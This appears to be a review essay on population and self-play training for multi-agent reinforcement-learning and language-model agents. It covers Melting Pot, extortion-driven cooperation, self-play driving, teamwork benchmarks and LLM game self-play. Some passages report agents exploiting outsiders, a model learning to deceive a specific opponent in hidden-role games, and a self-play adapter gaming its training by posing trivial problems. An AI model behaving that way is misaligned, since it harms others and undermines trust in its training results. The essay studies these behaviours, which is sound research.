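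In resident scenarios, focal agents outnumber the strangers, which tests whether their way of living together survives a few strangers. In visitor scenarios, the strangers are the majority, and the focal agents may have to adapt to their customs. Another type of scenario fills every place with copies of one focal agent to test what happens when everyone behaves the same way. The score is the average return of the focal agents alone, rescaled so that the worst agent in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1.

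One of the substrates, Clean Up, has seven players who earn points by picking fruit. The fruit stops growing if a nearby river gets too dirty, and cleaning the river earns no points. An agent that only picks fruit does well among cleaners and badly among other pickers. Some background agents are trained to clean only while others are cleaning.

A fixed division of labour is risky in this test because the evaluator draws focal agents at random. Suppose a population consists of two agents that always clean and five that always pick. If the evaluator draws seven times with replacement, the chance of drawing no cleaner is (5/7)^7, or about 9%.

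The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, most of them with mixed motives.

### Selfish and shared rewards

Leibo and colleagues tested three standard learning algorithms. For each substrate, they trained as many agents together as the game has players. They also trained a prosocial variant of each algorithm, in which every agent receives the group's average reward instead of its own.

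On average, prosocial agents did worse with strangers than selfish agents did. In the stag hunt, prosocial agents from two of the algorithms scored about as well as selfish agents during training but closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had trained only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

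Agapiou and colleagues retrained the agents with updated networks and again found that selfish agents did better overall, but this time prosocial agents did best in several games, including versions of the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. This reversal suggests that results for individual games depend on the implementation and the choice of scenarios. Agapiou and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank the algorithms, which they had not tuned carefully.

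The rescaled scores can also mislead. In a game called Coins, all the trained agents appeared to do well, but only because random play does extremely badly there. Recordings showed that none of them had learned to cooperate.

### The contest

In 2023, researchers held a public contest on four Melting Pot substrates: an eight-player prisoner's dilemma, a farming game in which players prefer different berries, a game about claiming territory, and Clean Up. According to *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), 23 teams reached the final evaluation on 51 held-out scenarios, and eight of those teams beat the best earlier baseline.

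The winning team wrote separate rules by hand for each substrate, including a way to tell its own agents from outsiders, without using any learning. The top two teams ranked highest because of a few substrates and did very badly on others. For ten days, teams could also see their scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios and adjust their agents, which made the test less strict. The organisers also suspect that the final scenarios resembled the public practice scenarios more than intended.

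In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the results to estimate what each entry was good at, based on labels for the social abilities each scenario demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention. The high-scoring entries stood out in scenarios that demanded none of these abilities, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. These estimates are rough, since some labels apply to only a handful of scenarios and the analysis kept only the seven labels that were associated with lower scores. But they are consistent with the hand-written winner's success, and make the contest poor evidence that any training method produces general social skill. In a successor contest for language-model agents, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), few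 agents generalised well across social settings either.

### Populations with different social preferences

The Melting Pot baselines were either all selfish or all prosocial. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave each agent its own preference about how rewards should be shared. They express it as an angle whose tangent is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. An angle of 0° means that the agent wants everything for itself, 45° means equal shares, and 90° means that it wants everything to go to others. At 75°, the others should earn about 3.7 times as much as the agent does. During training, each agent maximises

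own reward − w × |preferred angle − actual angle|,

where w sets how much the preference counts.

Thirty agents trained together, five to a game, in an early version of Clean Up and in HarvestPatch, where a patch of apples never recovers once someone eats its last apple. Some populations shared one angle, while others had angles scattered around an average, with a standard deviation between about 6° and 11°. In the table, an equality of 1 means that all agents earned the same:

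| Population | HarvestPatch: total return | HarvestPatch: equality | Clean Up: total return | Clean Up: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The fully altruistic populations earned a lot, but a few agents got most of it. Some agents had to eat the apples even though all were altruistic, and a small group specialised in doing so. The mixed populations avoided this. Their median agent earned more than the median agent in uniform populations in both HarvestPatch (p < 0.001) and Clean Up (p = 0.02).

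McKee and colleagues attribute the benefit to variety, but their comparison doesn't isolate variety's effect. The best mixed populations averaged 75°, and there was no uniform population at 75°. At 45°, where there were both kinds, mixed and uniform populations did about equally well, given the large differences between runs. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of angles seemed to help slightly in HarvestPatch when the average was high, but had no significant effect in Clean Up. Strong but incomplete altruism might therefore explain much of the benefit. The agents also played only with members of their own population, so the experiment provides little evidence about how they would play with strangers.

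Madhushani and colleagues filled that gap by using such a population as training partners. They trained four agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, where a negative angle means an agent likes others to lose. They froze these agents and trained a new, selfish agent with them. In the stag hunt, the new agent learned to cooperate mostly with cooperators and to defect against defectors. In chicken, it learned the reverse, which is also correct. In the prisoner's dilemma, it learned to defect against everyone.

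The population was varied, but defecting was the best response to every member because none of them rewarded cooperation or punished defection. Each partner's training reward was its own points times the cosine of its angle, plus the other player's points times the sine. For a partner at 60°, cooperating with a cooperator yields 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.87 = 4.1, while defecting yields 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. Against a defector, cooperating yields 4.3 and defecting 1.4. This partner therefore cooperates whatever the other player does, just as a selfish one always defects.

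The test scenarios, by contrast, included players who use tit-for-tat. Madhushani and colleagues compared the new agent with one trained in the same way with selfish partners, and with the selfish partners themselves:

| Game | Trained with mixed preferences | Trained with selfish partners | Selfish partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Chicken | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
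| Mushroom picking | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Variety in preferences helped a little in the stag hunt but had no clear benefit elsewhere. In the mushroom game, where some mushrooms feed the eater and others feed everyone else, variety in skill mattered more. Adding half-trained and untrained versions of the partners raised the score from 0.62 to 0.76 when preferences were mixed, and from 0.61 to 0.85 when they were selfish.

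### From extortion to cooperation

Partners that respond to what the agent does can change the result in the prisoner's dilemma. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues trained selfish agents in a 100-round version of the game (*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, 2026). In each round, two cooperators get 1 point each, two defectors get 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while its partner loses 1.

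Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy was defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Some of these strategies resemble tit-for-tat, others defect most of the time, and many follow no sensible plan. The learning agents remembered all previous rounds of the game but weren't told whom they were playing. They came to cooperate with each other under these conditions.

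Weis and colleagues explain this by extortion, which means making it worthwhile for an opponent to cooperate while keeping the larger share. Suppose an agent cooperates in three rounds out of four as long as its opponent always cooperates, and otherwise always defects. An opponent that always cooperates averages 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.5 points a round, which beats the 0 it would get from mutual defection. The extortionist averages 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25. Extortion works only against opponents that adapt, because one that always defects won't respond to the incentive.

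The researchers tested the explanation in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to adapt in context, working out during a game which strategy it faced and switching to the best response.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by exploiting its readiness to adapt.
3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperating more during the game, and training then reinforced this behaviour until both cooperated.

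When all this happens in one mixed population, the fixed strategies keep the agents adaptable. Adaptable agents can be extorted, and agents that try to extort each other end up cooperating.

Two changes to the setup removed the cooperation. When the learning agents played only each other, they ended in mutual defection. They also ended in mutual defection when the fixed strategies stayed in the population but each agent received, at the start of the game, its opponent's strategy or a signal that the opponent was another learner. An agent with that information doesn't need to learn about its opponent by playing.

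These two results alone also fit a simpler explanation. An agent that can't tell a learner from a fixed strategy that rewards cooperation might cooperate with both to be safe. The third stage is better evidence for extortion, because cooperation grew there without any fixed strategies in the population.

The result was less stable with A2C, a more common learning method, than with the main method Weis and colleagues used. Their main method trains a network to predict how the game will continue and uses simulated continuations to choose moves. With A2C, pairs of extortionists at first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. In the full mixed population, agents trained with either method reached cooperation.

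The game is also about as simple as a social dilemma can be, with two players, two moves, and fixed opponents that remember only one round. Identifying such an opponent within 100 rounds is much easier than understanding a stranger in Clean Up, where cooperation takes many steps and a player may not see who is cleaning. Even in purely cooperative kitchen games, some networks built to adapt in context failed to adapt to unfamiliar partners.

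### Many drivers in one network

Driving is a mixed-motive game with far more at stake, and self-play has produced strong results in it without a population of separate networks. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in a simulator called Gigaflow. Training used no human driving data, yet the policy beat the previous best method when tested among recorded human drivers. They report that it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation.

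All the vehicles share one network, but they don't all want the same thing. According to *SHRED* (2026), which describes a related method, the variety in Gigaflow comes mainly from extra inputs to this shared network. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, explain how this works in their own system, which follows Gigaflow's approach. At the start of each episode, every vehicle draws random weights for its rewards and penalties, and the network receives them as an input. A crash, for example, costs

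C × (1 + 0.1 × speed in metres per second),

where C is between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, a driver with C = 0.9 loses 1.8 points in a crash and a driver with C = 0.1 loses only 0.2, which is less than the 0.25 points for reaching the next point on its route. One network can therefore play cautious and reckless drivers, and each vehicle has to cope with others whose goals it can't see.

The drivers behaved differently. About one vehicle in ten had a C below 0.1, but these were involved in 49% of collisions between vehicles. Other variation had no visible effect. For example, once the penalty weight for leaving the road exceeded 0.25, raising it further did not make vehicles more careful.

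Sisask and colleagues' drivers also developed customs that differ from human ones. In 63 test situations, a vehicle on a main road met one coming from a side road with a stop line. No vehicles crashed, but in 59% of cases the vehicle on the main road gave way, where a human driver would expect the other car to wait. Hiding the stop lines changed who gave way in only one situation. The training reward had no term for right of way, so the drivers found their own way of deciding who goes first.

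These failures may not apply to Gigaflow. Sisask and colleagues used a different map and networks about a tenth of the size, and their policies scored about 30 on a standard benchmark, compared with 93 for Gigaflow's. But *SPACeR* (2025) describes the same general danger, that drivers trained by self-play may diverge from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people. One remedy is to add some human data to self-play, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) do in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. Training with varied goals can prepare a driver for careless strangers, but it doesn't teach the driver which arbitrary conventions people have chosen.

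### Cooperating against outsiders

A population can also teach its members to treat outsiders badly. In the Melting Pot contest, teams with high scores often left the background agents with low returns. In one recorded game, two agents from the same team eliminated the only outsider and then shared the territory.

Trivedi and colleagues reply that the ranking counted only the focal agents' returns, so teams had no reason to consider the other agents. They recommend adding measures of how the whole group fares. The problem was worse with hand-written rules than with learned policies, so the contest is weaker evidence against population training.

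But learned agents can acquire the same habit. The agents of Weis and colleagues learned to cooperate with each other, but during training they mostly defected once they had identified a fixed strategy that did not retaliate as tit-for-tat does. Their reward favored this, since defecting against a partner who always cooperates earns 2 points a round instead of 1. In XLand's version of chicken, later agents also tended to dominate the earliest ones.

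Letting agents punish one another is not enough to prevent this. In McKee and colleagues' games, any player could take 50 points from another by giving up 1 of its own. Selfish agents did this so often early in training that their returns were negative. They then learned to stop punishing, but not to preserve the apples or clean the river.

Changing the agents' objectives helps outsiders more. In the first Melting Pot experiments, Leibo and colleagues found that background agents earned more on average when they played with prosocial agents. In chicken, inequality also rose slightly, probably because only some background agents found a prosocial player to exploit. A prosocial agent that also adapts to others' behavior might avoid being exploited. Weis and Madhushani did not test this combination, because all the adaptive agents they trained were selfish.

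## Do populations still help now that agents are language models?

Most of the agents described so far learned about others only from the co-players they trained with. A large language model is first trained on human writing, which is full of people bargaining, giving directions, breaking promises and apologising. It can also talk, so two models that must choose the same door out of ten identical ones don't need a convention from training. One can propose the third door and the other can agree. Such a model might cooperate with strangers without ever training in a population.

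### Strangers who can talk

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested this with mazes on a 6 × 6 grid. Two models each received a copy of the same maze with about half the squares hidden, so only the two copies together showed the whole maze. The models had to agree on every move, had up to 50 turns of conversation, and could describe the maze however they liked. Another model then read the conversation and extracted the agreed route. The score was the share of the distance to the goal that the pair covered, so a pair that needed 8 steps and stopped 2 steps short got 0.75.

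The researchers also had each of 32 models solve the mazes alone, once with the full map and once with both half-hidden maps. About half of the models were nearly perfect with the full map, and about a third did significantly worse with the two half-hidden maps. Almost all did significantly worse when working with a second copy of themselves than when working alone.

This failure differs from the one in Hanabi and Overcooked, where self-play agents do well with their own copies because they share a fixed convention. The language models had no fixed way of describing a maze, so they had to agree on one in conversation, and often they didn't. In one game, two copies of Grok 3 both wrote positions as pairs of numbers, but one put the row first and the other the column. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which read the same in either order, so the difference wasn't obvious at first.

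How the conversation opens strongly affects the score. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In a sample opening, o3 defined the coordinates, gave the starting position and asked for the squares it couldn't see. When it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 substantially raised the scores of two weaker models. Familiarity sometimes mattered too, since GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each did better with copies of themselves than with each other.

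Those models are now several generations old. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 18 newer ones on 240 tasks based on accident reports, clinical cases, coding problems and negotiations, among other sources. Each model first tried every task alone with all the information, and only the tasks it solved counted towards its score. It then joined a small team in which one teammate followed a script and any others were language models from various developers. In the ordinary version, the scripted teammate behaved well. In the test version it caused a problem, for example by pressing for an unsafe shortcut or threatening to walk out of a negotiation. The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the models:

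| Model | Ordinary team | Difficult teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.8 | 76.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.9 | 71.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 88.1 | 59.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.1 | 39.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.6 | 19.1 |

A score of 100 means a model loses nothing by joining a team, and the best models now fall only two to four points short of that in ordinary teamwork. The gap that Davidson and colleagues found seems to have narrowed a lot, at least for these models. The comparison is indirect, though, because the newer tasks don't require a team to invent its own way of describing a maze.

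Language models still struggle with difficult teammates. The five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic refused unsafe shortcuts in at least 93% of tests, but they passed only 45% of the tests in which an upset teammate withdrew while holding a key fact. They did worst in negotiations where the goal was the best deal for both sides together. They found the best split every time when they worked alone and could see both sides' needs. They found it in 84% of runs with an ordinary teammate, but in only 14% with one who pushed, appealed to guilt and threatened to leave. In these runs, they asked about the teammate's needs 99% of the time but then accepted the teammate's weaker offer 81% of the time.

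Giving in lost little value, since these deals were still worth 95% of the best total on average. But longer reasoning doesn't seem to fix the habit. Claude Opus 5.5 gave in to the pushy teammate in 90% of runs at its default setting and in 96% when it reasoned for longer. Practice with many kinds of bargainer might teach a model to hold firm, though the benchmark doesn't test any training method. It also can't show that pretraining explains the good results in ordinary teams, because the models may have practised with other agents later in their training.

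### Practising on games

Language models can also train by self-play. In SPIRAL, a 2025 method, one model plays both sides of Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker and a simple negotiation game. As *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the model earns 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and training subtracts the average result for that game and seat. If the first player averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4, so the model gets no credit just for moving first.

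Researchers hope that skills such as planning and weighing probabilities carry over from games to other problems, but measurements of this benefit disagree. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 47.0 on seven mathematics tests for a model trained with SPIRAL and 42.6 for the same model without it. When Feng and colleagues ran SPIRAL's own code, the score on a set of 40 competition problems fell from 50% to 45%, but a difference of two problems is weak evidence that SPIRAL does harm. Feng and colleagues argue that a reward for winning also reinforces tricks that work in only one game, such as remembering that a king beats a queen.

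In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) added a cooperative game, Hanabi. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by self-play on Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker and a miniature Hanabi, then tested it on Connect Four, Leduc poker and a harder version of Hanabi. When the model worked alone, its average score on reasoning tests rose from 60.7 to 62.8, slightly below the 63.8 of a model trained with SPIRAL. The gains in unseen games were larger, at 28.7% in Leduc poker and 22.9% in the harder Hanabi.

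In the competitive games, the model faced search programs or equilibrium strategies that it had not trained against, so those results are some evidence of how well it would play against new opponents. In Hanabi it played only with itself, and the failures of earlier self-play agents in that game show that an agent's good score with a copy of itself is no evidence that it would play well with new partners.

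### Unseen games and unseen opponents

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, measured the two kinds of novelty separately. They used games with hidden roles, such as Werewolves, in which villagers must find two werewolves who know each other. Qwen3-4B first learned to imitate turns from games that stronger models had won. It then took one seat in each training game, with frozen copies of the imitation-trained model as teammates and the larger Gemma 3 27B as the opposing team, and learned from winning or losing. It trained on three games and was new to three others:

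| Test | Win rate after imitation | After reinforcement learning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained games, training opponent | 56.7% | 81.1% | 24.4 |
| Unseen games, training opponent | 39.7% | 54.4% | 14.7 |
| Trained games, unseen opponent | 46.4% | 57.2% | 10.8 |
| Unseen games, unseen opponent | 31.9% | 37.5% | 5.6 |

The gain shrinks to less than a quarter when both the games and the opponent are new. The figures for unseen games are somewhat inflated, because He and colleagues chose the model version that did best on them. In a second run with the same recipe, the win rate in unseen games against the training opponent had dropped to 38.1% by the same point in training, slightly below where it started.

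Whether the improvement carried over to a new opponent depended on the model's role. Players who had to find the hidden side improved by about 16 points against both the training opponent and the new one. They had learned to share information and coordinate their votes, which helps against any opponent. Hidden players improved from 51.9% to 74.4% against the training opponent but stayed at 37.5% against the new one, apparently because they had learned to deceive one particular model. He and colleagues suggest that learning to deceive new opponents may require training against a diverse pool, though they did not do this.

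They did vary which seats the learner controlled. When it controlled its whole team, it matched the main method in the games it trained on but won only about 47% of games it hadn't seen. When it played both teams, training collapsed after about 90 steps, and the model began writing until it hit the length limit. So practice alongside frozen teammates seems to help. But in the win-rate tests the trained model played every seat on its team, so it never had to cooperate with an unfamiliar teammate.

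Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) come a little closer to testing that in *One Model, All Roles*. They trained a model by having it play everyone in a conversation, such as two gardeners whose plants compete for space, then paired it with a copy of itself from before this training. A GPT-5 model rated the trained version higher on skills such as compromise and persuasion. This is a mild test, because the partner was an earlier version of the same model and a GPT-5 judge had also supplied the training reward.

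### Inventing more games

SPIRAL's three games offer little variety, so *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to invent more. The model wrote rules within templates for board games, betting games and negotiations, while fixed code kept every game zero-sum and controlled what each player could see. A second model then programmed the same rules independently, and the system rejected any game in which the two versions produced different outcomes. Including SPIRAL's three games, the final set had 29 families of games with 336 variants.

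With so many variants, each comes up only a few times in training, so SPIRAL's running average for each game becomes unreliable. GameSmith plays each selected variant five times in a batch and compares every result with the average of two estimates, the mean result of the other four plays and a prediction from the game's rules and size. If the other plays average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, a win counts as 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, before a correction for the position on the board.

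The average scores on 13 reasoning tests were:

| Stage of training | SPIRAL's three games | GameSmith's games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| After imitating a larger model's play | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| After further self-play | 62.5 | 64.9 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the larger model's games against itself. Imitating the same model's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems worked almost as well, averaging 60.8. Self-play then added about two points with either set of games.

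More variety in the games did help. With the same amount of recorded play, the average rose from 59.1 with 4 families of games to 63.5 with 23. As in XLand, this is evidence that varied tasks help. It doesn't show what varied co-players would add, because the model's opponent in the self-play stage was always a copy of itself.

### Teachers and students on one frozen model

A population of separate language models takes up a lot of memory. *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) reduces the memory needed by using adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. All the adapters share one frozen coding model with 7 billion weights. The shared model takes tens of gigabytes, and each adapter adds only tens of megabytes.

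In the main experiment, four adapters are teachers that write programming problems, and four are students that solve them. A problem may ask for a program's output, for an input that produces a given output, or for the program itself. Training repeats these steps:

1. **Match.** Each teacher gets one student. The system rates all adapters by how their past matches went and prefers evenly matched pairs, in a variant of AlphaStar's prioritised fictitious self-play.
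2. **Set and solve.** The teacher writes a batch of problems, and the student makes eight attempts at each valid one. A computer checks the answers by running code.
3. **Reward.** The student gets 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. The teacher gets −1 for a broken problem, 0 if every attempt fails, and otherwise the share of attempts that fail.
4. **Replace.** Every ten steps, new adapters take the places of the lowest-rated teacher and the lowest-rated student.

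The teacher's reward favours problems that are hard but solvable, much as PAIRED's reward does for mazes:

| Successful attempts out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's reward | 0 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0 |

PopuLoRA makes each new adapter by mutating one strong adapter or crossing two, so it is "population-based training" in both senses of the term. One kind of mutation adds random noise to a third of the adapter's layers, and another deletes some of its components. One kind of cross takes each layer from either parent at random. Making a new adapter takes seconds, and in tests the new ones caught up with their parents within about 20 training steps.

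The comparison was with a single adapter that wrote problems and solved them itself. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved at the first attempt:

| Test | Single adapter | Average of the population |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 76.8 | 78.7 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 69.3 | 70.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 17.3 | 27.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 59.4 | 69.8 |
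| Average of seven mathematics tests | 34.1 | 38.2 |

The single adapter had learned to generate easy problems for itself. After 100 steps, one of its programs just multiplied a number by three. In the population, the problems grew more complex, and the advantage alternated between teachers and students.

Each adapter in the population received as much training as the single adapter, so the population received eight times as much in total. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of a population from the benefit of more training. The population took only 31% longer to train, because the adapters share most of the computation. Training the single adapter for longer might not have helped, given how trivial its problems had become, but Creus Castanyer and colleagues did not try it.

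Their smaller experiment also weakens the case for a population. One teacher and one student already beat the single adapter on most tests, and the researchers attribute the improvement mainly to separating these roles. Eight teachers and eight students gave mixed results, although that run had completed only half of its training. All the final tests were programming or mathematics problems, so they didn't measure how an adapter would do with an unfamiliar partner or opponent.

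### New questions that repeat old ones

Separate roles do not guarantee lasting progress. In R-Zero, one model writes questions and another answers them. R-Zero penalises questions that share wording with others in the same batch, but Li and colleagues found in *R-Diverse* that its questions still became more repetitive. GPT-4o compared new questions with the most similar earlier ones, and the share it rated equivalent rose from 71% to 84% over training. The average mathematics score peaked at 49.1 after three rounds and fell to 42.9 after five, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6.

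A question about chickens and rabbits can require the same calculation as one about cars and wheels, even if they share few words. To detect such repetition, R-Diverse translates every question into a short program, which removes the story and keeps the method of solution. It then penalises questions whose programs resemble any earlier ones, including those from previous rounds, and mixes some old questions back into training.

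With these changes, the score kept rising, reaching 52.6 after five rounds. It reached 49.6 without the penalty for resembling questions from earlier rounds, and 50.5 without the comparison of programs. The share of repeated questions fell only from 59% to 53%, even though the method was designed to prevent repetition.

### Strategies written as code

A language model can also supply a population's variety directly. In PopGen, it wrote cooperative partners as programs. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) applies the same idea to competition and tests it on Car Tag, a game in which a pursuer chases an evader. The language model receives the code for a strategy on each side and the result of their match, then writes a new strategy. Writing whole programs lets it jump from driving in circles to following a wave, or to a tree search, where ordinary training would make many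 small changes.

Their simplest version keeps one strategy per side and tries to improve it. A second version collects new strategies regardless of how well they play. The third, which did best overall, works like MAP-Elites:

1. The language model sees a strategy, some similar ones and an opponent, and writes something "interestingly new".
2. The system finds the most similar strategies in its collection, and the language model judges whether the new one really differs from them.
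3. If it does, it joins the collection. Otherwise it competes with the most similar strategy, and the better of the two stays.

The language model judges what is new, so a person doesn't have to choose the features, as they do in MAP-Elites. Both the simplest version and the third version produced strategies that beat strong human-designed ones. Since the simplest version keeps no population, much of the benefit seems to come from knowledge already in the language model.

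### What is left for a population to do?

None of these experiments varies the number of different co-players at fixed total compute and then tests the trained agents with unfamiliar co-players. Without such a test, the case for populations of language models rests mostly on specific weaknesses that a population might fix. The best candidates are the hidden roles that He and colleagues studied, where nothing the model learned against one opponent worked against another. A direct test would replace Gemma 3 with a pool of several models and change nothing else. Small agents trained against a mixture of fixed opponents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma learned to work out whom they were facing, and language models might learn the same from a mixed pool.

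Such a pool need not be expensive, because developers have already trained many different models. But ready-made models may share the habits that need correcting. The leading models mostly give in to a pushy negotiator, so a pool of them would give a learner little practice against a partner who refuses to concede. Wu and colleagues scripted their difficult teammates, and someone who wanted to train a model to cope with such partners would probably have to do the same, or reward some members of the population for being stubborn.
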